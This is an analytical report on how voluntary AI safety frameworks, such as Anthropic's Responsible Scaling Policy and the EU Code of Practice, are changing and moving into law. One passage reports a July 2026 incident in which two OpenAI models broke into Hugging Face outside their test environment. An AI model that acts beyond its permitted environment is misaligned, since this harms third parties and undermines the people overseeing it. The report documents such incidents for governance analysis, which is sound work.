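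In May 2025 Anthropic activated the stricter set of safeguards, which it calls ASL-3. The EU's duties on general-purpose models did not apply until that August, so the company was acting on its own policy. The safeguards include classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026), reviewing the policy's first two and a half years, says it applied the safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had definitely passed a threshold. It credits the policy with pushing it to develop them and describes the cost as reasonable.

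That is the company's own account, but other companies behaved similarly. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic had also made its own standard a little easier to meet. Its change log shows that on 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee stealing the model (Anthropic, 2026).

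The larger change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, one entry covers models that could help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models be able to resist even well-staffed attackers, while it promises for its own part to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use.

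One reason Anthropic gives is that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also says that test results had proved too ambiguous to persuade outsiders that a threshold had been crossed, that the US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness, and that some of the safeguards might be impossible for a single company. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

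Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw the revision as a broken promise and that some now consider such commitments worthless. A defender writing in a personal capacity on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. The defender concedes that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding.

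Both sides have a point. Anthropic changed its policy openly and under the policy's own rules, and in April 2026 it added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. But being free to pause is much weaker than committing to pause. Anthropic kept the promise it could keep regardless of what its competitors did, but withdrew the one that might have put it behind them, and did so before having to act on it. This is a serious problem for a voluntary approach to catastrophic risk, because the most dangerous models are likely to need the most expensive safeguards.

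xAI's case is simpler. Its framework committed it to share the results of its evaluations, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. In August it replaced the February draft of the framework with a final version. Stelling and colleagues found that a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards had gone, and that a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" had become "may notify". The draft's specific capability thresholds had gone too, and Grok 4 had exceeded those for cyber capabilities. xAI gave no clear reason for the changes. The order of events looks bad, though it does not prove that the company rewrote the framework to suit the model.

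Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework covers more risks, including manipulation and misalignment, but Stelling and colleagues found its wording vaguer. An earlier version gave doubling the historical rate of progress as an example of the danger level for AI that speeds up AI research, but the new one gives no number. The company can also now consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Stelling and colleagues again found no clear justification for the changes.

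By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. Some of the companies made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, has argued, correctly, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. But if every company measures itself against the others, one company lowering its standards gives the rest a reason to lower theirs. Barrett and his co-authors hoped that shared norms would let developers compete without compromising on safety. The norms did spread, and Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. However, developers have followed the norms least reliably when doing so could mean stopping development.

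### Whether outsiders can hold companies to their word

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current frameworks are more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold them to account. It is hard to show that a company has broken a vague commitment, and executives usually make the final decision. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can override the internal group that advises it on safety.

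Even so, published frameworks give outsiders something to compare, which they did not have when companies kept their methods private. Stelling and colleagues could not have noticed that a number was missing from the newer version of Google DeepMind's policy if the company had kept either version private. If a company tells a regulator that a measure is impractical, the regulator can also point to a competitor that has already promised it. This supports Barrett's idea that voluntary practice can supply content for law, even where it fails to restrain developers.

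Developers have been compared much more than they have been audited, however. Of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded, G42 made the strongest commitment to auditing, promising annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic promised a review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether they worked. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic's 2026 policy goes further than its earlier promise by requiring outside experts to review its risk reports in some circumstances, though the company said in February that its current models did not yet trigger this requirement.

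Without such access, outsiders depend on companies to report their own failures. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

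## Evidence on whether voluntary standards become law

Barrett's second premise is that voluntary guidance gets written into law. By December 2026 the EU, California and New York had included parts of developers' voluntary practice in their rules for the most advanced models. Most of what they adopted is procedural. A company must have a safety framework, show it to the authorities or the public, and follow it, but the company still largely decides how much risk is acceptable.

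### How the EU Code of Practice came about

The AI Act called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, chose chairs and vice-chairs with no financial interest in the industry, and they started work in October 2024. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) count 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 to one on the second in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs also held workshops for providers. In total, more than 1,000 people took part, according to *From Code to Compliance*, a study by the European think tank interface. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

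The chapter on safety and security, which matters most for catastrophic risk, contains ten commitments and applies only to models with systemic risk. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs say they assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. They warn that the Act's computing threshold may soon cover far more models than they had in mind.

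By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Uptake was good for a voluntary document, but the signatories had a strong reason to sign because the duties behind the Code were about to become legally binding anyway.

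Those duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. According to Gao (2026), in the Chinese-language article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

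The AI Office may struggle to use these powers well. The chairs wanted its safety unit to have 100 staff, but days before enforcement began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36.

OpenAI confirmed that, in a July 2026 incident, two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, outside their test environment. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Signatories of the Code commit to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Benifei's complaint does not prove that OpenAI missed that deadline, but the reporting duty already applied, and the Commission could not yet penalise anyone for ignoring it.

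### What the Code took from earlier work

The chairs wrote in the third draft that they drew on research into AI governance, international approaches and industry best practice. The final chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), does not cite the Berkeley Profile or name the NIST AI RMF or any ISO standard. The only outside guidance it names is a RAND report on protecting model weights, though it says signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same ground. Barrett's group may have influenced the drafters through the consultations or the wider literature, but the text contains no evidence of it.

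The influence of company practice is easier to see. The first commitment is to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework", much like the frontier safety frameworks that companies had published since 2023. Signatories divide each main risk into tiers based on what a model can do, as the companies already did to set their thresholds. Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, as the ISO standards recommend. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair for risk assessment, was lead author on the Oxford study that recommended combining the two approaches.

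In some places the Code asks for things that companies had been reluctant to promise:

- **Open-ended testing.** Signatories test for unexpected behaviour as well as known dangers.
- **Outside evaluators.** Independent experts test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company searches for qualified evaluators and finds none.
- **Freedom to publish.** For outside evaluators who test a model after release, a company cannot normally hold back findings for more than 30 business days.

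This is evidence for Barrett's view that voluntary practice can be a starting point for stronger rules.

The Code is also narrower than the Berkeley Profile, in which Barrett and his co-authors deliberately treated harms to individuals and catastrophic harms together. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and privacy harms appear only among the examples that signatories draw on when looking for further risks. Civil society groups objected to this ranking in a March 2025 letter to the Commission (CDT, *Civil society's urgent warning*).

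The Code now influences company practice in turn. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, published a safety framework template that any developer can use. The template drew primarily on the Code and secondarily on companies' existing policies.

### European harmonised standards

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) describes the Code as an interim measure until the EU adopts harmonised standards for general-purpose models. No such standard exists yet.

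The Commission's existing request, from May 2023, concerns high-risk systems and covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The work falls mainly to JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge (2026) counted 40 finished or ongoing projects there in November 2025, 31 of which were meant to become harmonised standards.

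The first approval came in June 2026, three years after the request. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) announces EN 18286, which describes a quality management system for companies subject to the Act. CEN-CENELEC expected the Commission to cite the standard in the Official Journal later that year. Until the Commission does so, following the standard gives a company no presumption of conformity. Even after citation, the standard will not cover the duties on general-purpose models.

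### State laws in the US

Barrett and his co-authors suggested in 2022 that courts might treat use of the NIST AI RMF as a sign of due care. In 2024, Colorado included a similar idea in a statute on discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. A company that found and fixed a violation through its own testing or review could defend itself by showing that it otherwise followed the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. Colorado postponed the statute's start to the end of June 2026, then repealed and replaced it that year, as Dhiman notes, so companies had little or no time to use the defence.

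Texas adopted a similar defence in its Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026 and refers to NIST's profile for generative AI. This kind of defence has therefore lasted longer than Colorado's statute, but neither law was written with catastrophic risk in mind.

California's SB 53 became law after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended "trust but verify", in which companies publish information about their safety practices and outsiders can check it. Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke, two of Barrett's co-authors, reviewed a draft. This is a documented link between the Berkeley group and the state's policy debate, although the list of reviewers doesn't show what either of them changed.

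Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law does not specify which standards count or how closely a company must follow them. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened commitments in 2025 without giving a clear reason.

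New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will impose similar duties from January 2027.

Together these two laws are the clearest American case of voluntary practice becoming binding. Publishing a framework was voluntary in 2023 but is now a legal duty for the largest developers in California. However, requiring companies to keep their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that publishes a precise threshold can break the law by crossing it, so it faces much less legal risk if it promises only "appropriate" safeguards.

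### Federal proposals and a US standard for frontier AI

Neither of the two 2023 congressional bills that Barrett and his co-authors cited as examples became law; both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three newer proposals, none of which has become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, which also houses NIST, and let the government block dangerous models.

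The bills differ in how much they would require of developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. The last two come closer to Barrett's 2023 recommendations on evaluation and oversight.

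INCITS, a US committee that writes information technology standards, is developing a framework for frontier AI as a formal standard (project 594202x). ANSI invited volunteers to help write it in June 2026. The framework is meant to cover the whole process of managing the "unique risks" of frontier AI, including the possible creation of advanced cyber or biological threats.

Industry has a large part in the framework. The draft agenda for a July conference, ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), says the framework draws on risk management processes that leading developers have published. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, was to moderate the session. The agenda calls the framework "newly approved", but ANSI was still inviting people to help write it six weeks earlier, so this probably refers to approval of the project to write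 it.

The speaker from Berkeley was to be Deepika Raman, who co-wrote version 1.1 of the Profile with Barrett. She was also first author of *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which addresses where to set such thresholds, a question the frameworks and laws mostly leave open. Her planned place on the panel is the closest known connection between the Profile's authors and a formal standard for frontier AI, though it does not make her an author of that standard.

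### One idea on its way into law: the limit on acceptable risk

If Barrett is right, guidance will gain force as it moves from voluntary documents into law. The limit on acceptable risk is a good test of this because it determines when a developer has to stop. The table traces that limit through four documents in order of date. Only the first step is documented as borrowing, since the Profile explicitly builds on NIST.

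| Document | What is binding | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF (2023) | Nothing | How much risk it will tolerate |
| Berkeley Profile, step Map 1.5 (2023, updated 2025) | Nothing | Where to set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risk |
| EU Code, Measures 4.1 and 4.2 (2025) | The Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk; the Code is one way to meet it | Where its risk tiers lie and which risks are acceptable, with reasons given to the AI Office |
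| California's SB 53 (2025) | Publishing a framework that covers thresholds, and complying with it | The thresholds themselves |

The EU Code has the most developed version. Suppose a company worries that its next model could help people make biological weapons. It might define one tier for a model that is no more useful than a search engine, a second for one that helps a novice, and a third for one that helps an expert design something new. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company then tests the model and adds a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards. It may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, and it must explain that judgement to the AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market.

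Under NIST's framework, a company could write down its risk tolerance and show it to no one. The idea has since gained force in Europe and California. In Europe, a regulator can now question the company's reasoning and demand changes. In California, the public can read the company's own framework, and the attorney general can sue if the company departs from it.

But no one has set the limit itself. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. This definition identifies the events developers should plan for, but not how likely such an event may be. New York's legislature came closer in June 2025, when it passed a bill that would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

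Formal standards may not fill the gap either. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that a standard for AI in general cannot set meaningful performance thresholds, because the tolerable error depends on the use. A miss rate that is fine for moderating online posts would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose general standards for the process, with separate profiles that add thresholds for each field. A profile for frontier models could set thresholds for catastrophic risk, but choosing them would be as much a political decision as a technical one.

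### Are standards bodies too slow and too close to industry?

Europe's experience supports the complaint that standards develop too slowly. Three years passed between the Commission's request and the first approved standard, while several generations of models came out. According to White's *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, a report on a 2026 summit, some European organisations argue that they cannot comply effectively with the Act without the promised standards.

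Hennessy and Mügge report that JTC 21 has over 1,000 experts, many of them from large technology companies. Civil society members have alleged that these companies have captured the process and that it lacks transparency. Hennessy and Mügge also question whether such committees should settle ethical matters at all, such as how much bias in an algorithm is acceptable, and the same doubt applies to how many deaths a developer may risk.

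One reply is that practice can become rules without a standards committee. The AI Office picked the chairs of the EU Code for their independence, and they produced a detailed text in about nine months. Companies commented on the drafts but did not write them. They still have some influence over what the Code means, because it defines "best practice" as whatever providers of these models accept as best. The drafters limited this influence by often requiring the "state of the art", which they define as going beyond best practice.

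Governments can also check what a committee produces. Consultants assess each European standard against the law before the Commission cites it. Hennessy and Mügge also found that EU officials were unusually active in the working groups on AI, though their account rests partly on ten off-the-record interviews, so others cannot easily verify it. Nothing requires a comparable check on the INCITS framework. If a state or Congress later refers to the framework, lawmakers will need to examine how much of it restates what companies were already doing.

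### Can voluntary standards delay or replace law?

Late standards have already helped to delay parts of the EU's AI Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed linking the start of the Act's high-risk duties to the availability of standards. The final agreement instead set fixed but later dates, moving the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and those on systems built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Hennessy and Mügge describe a pattern that scholars call substitution, in which weaker private rules displace or challenge public regulation. A company could use the INCITS framework this way by telling Congress that the industry already has a standard and needs no statute.

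The duties for general-purpose models, by contrast, started on time in August 2025 although no harmonised standard existed, because the Code was ready and providers could also show compliance by other means. SB 53 does not depend on a finished standard either, since it requires companies to explain how they use whatever standards exist. The high-risk rules therefore seem to have been delayed because their legal duties depended on an unfinished standard.

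Lawmakers can avoid this delay by setting the date before the guidance is ready. Barrett's plan has no such date, so it could be delayed in the same way.
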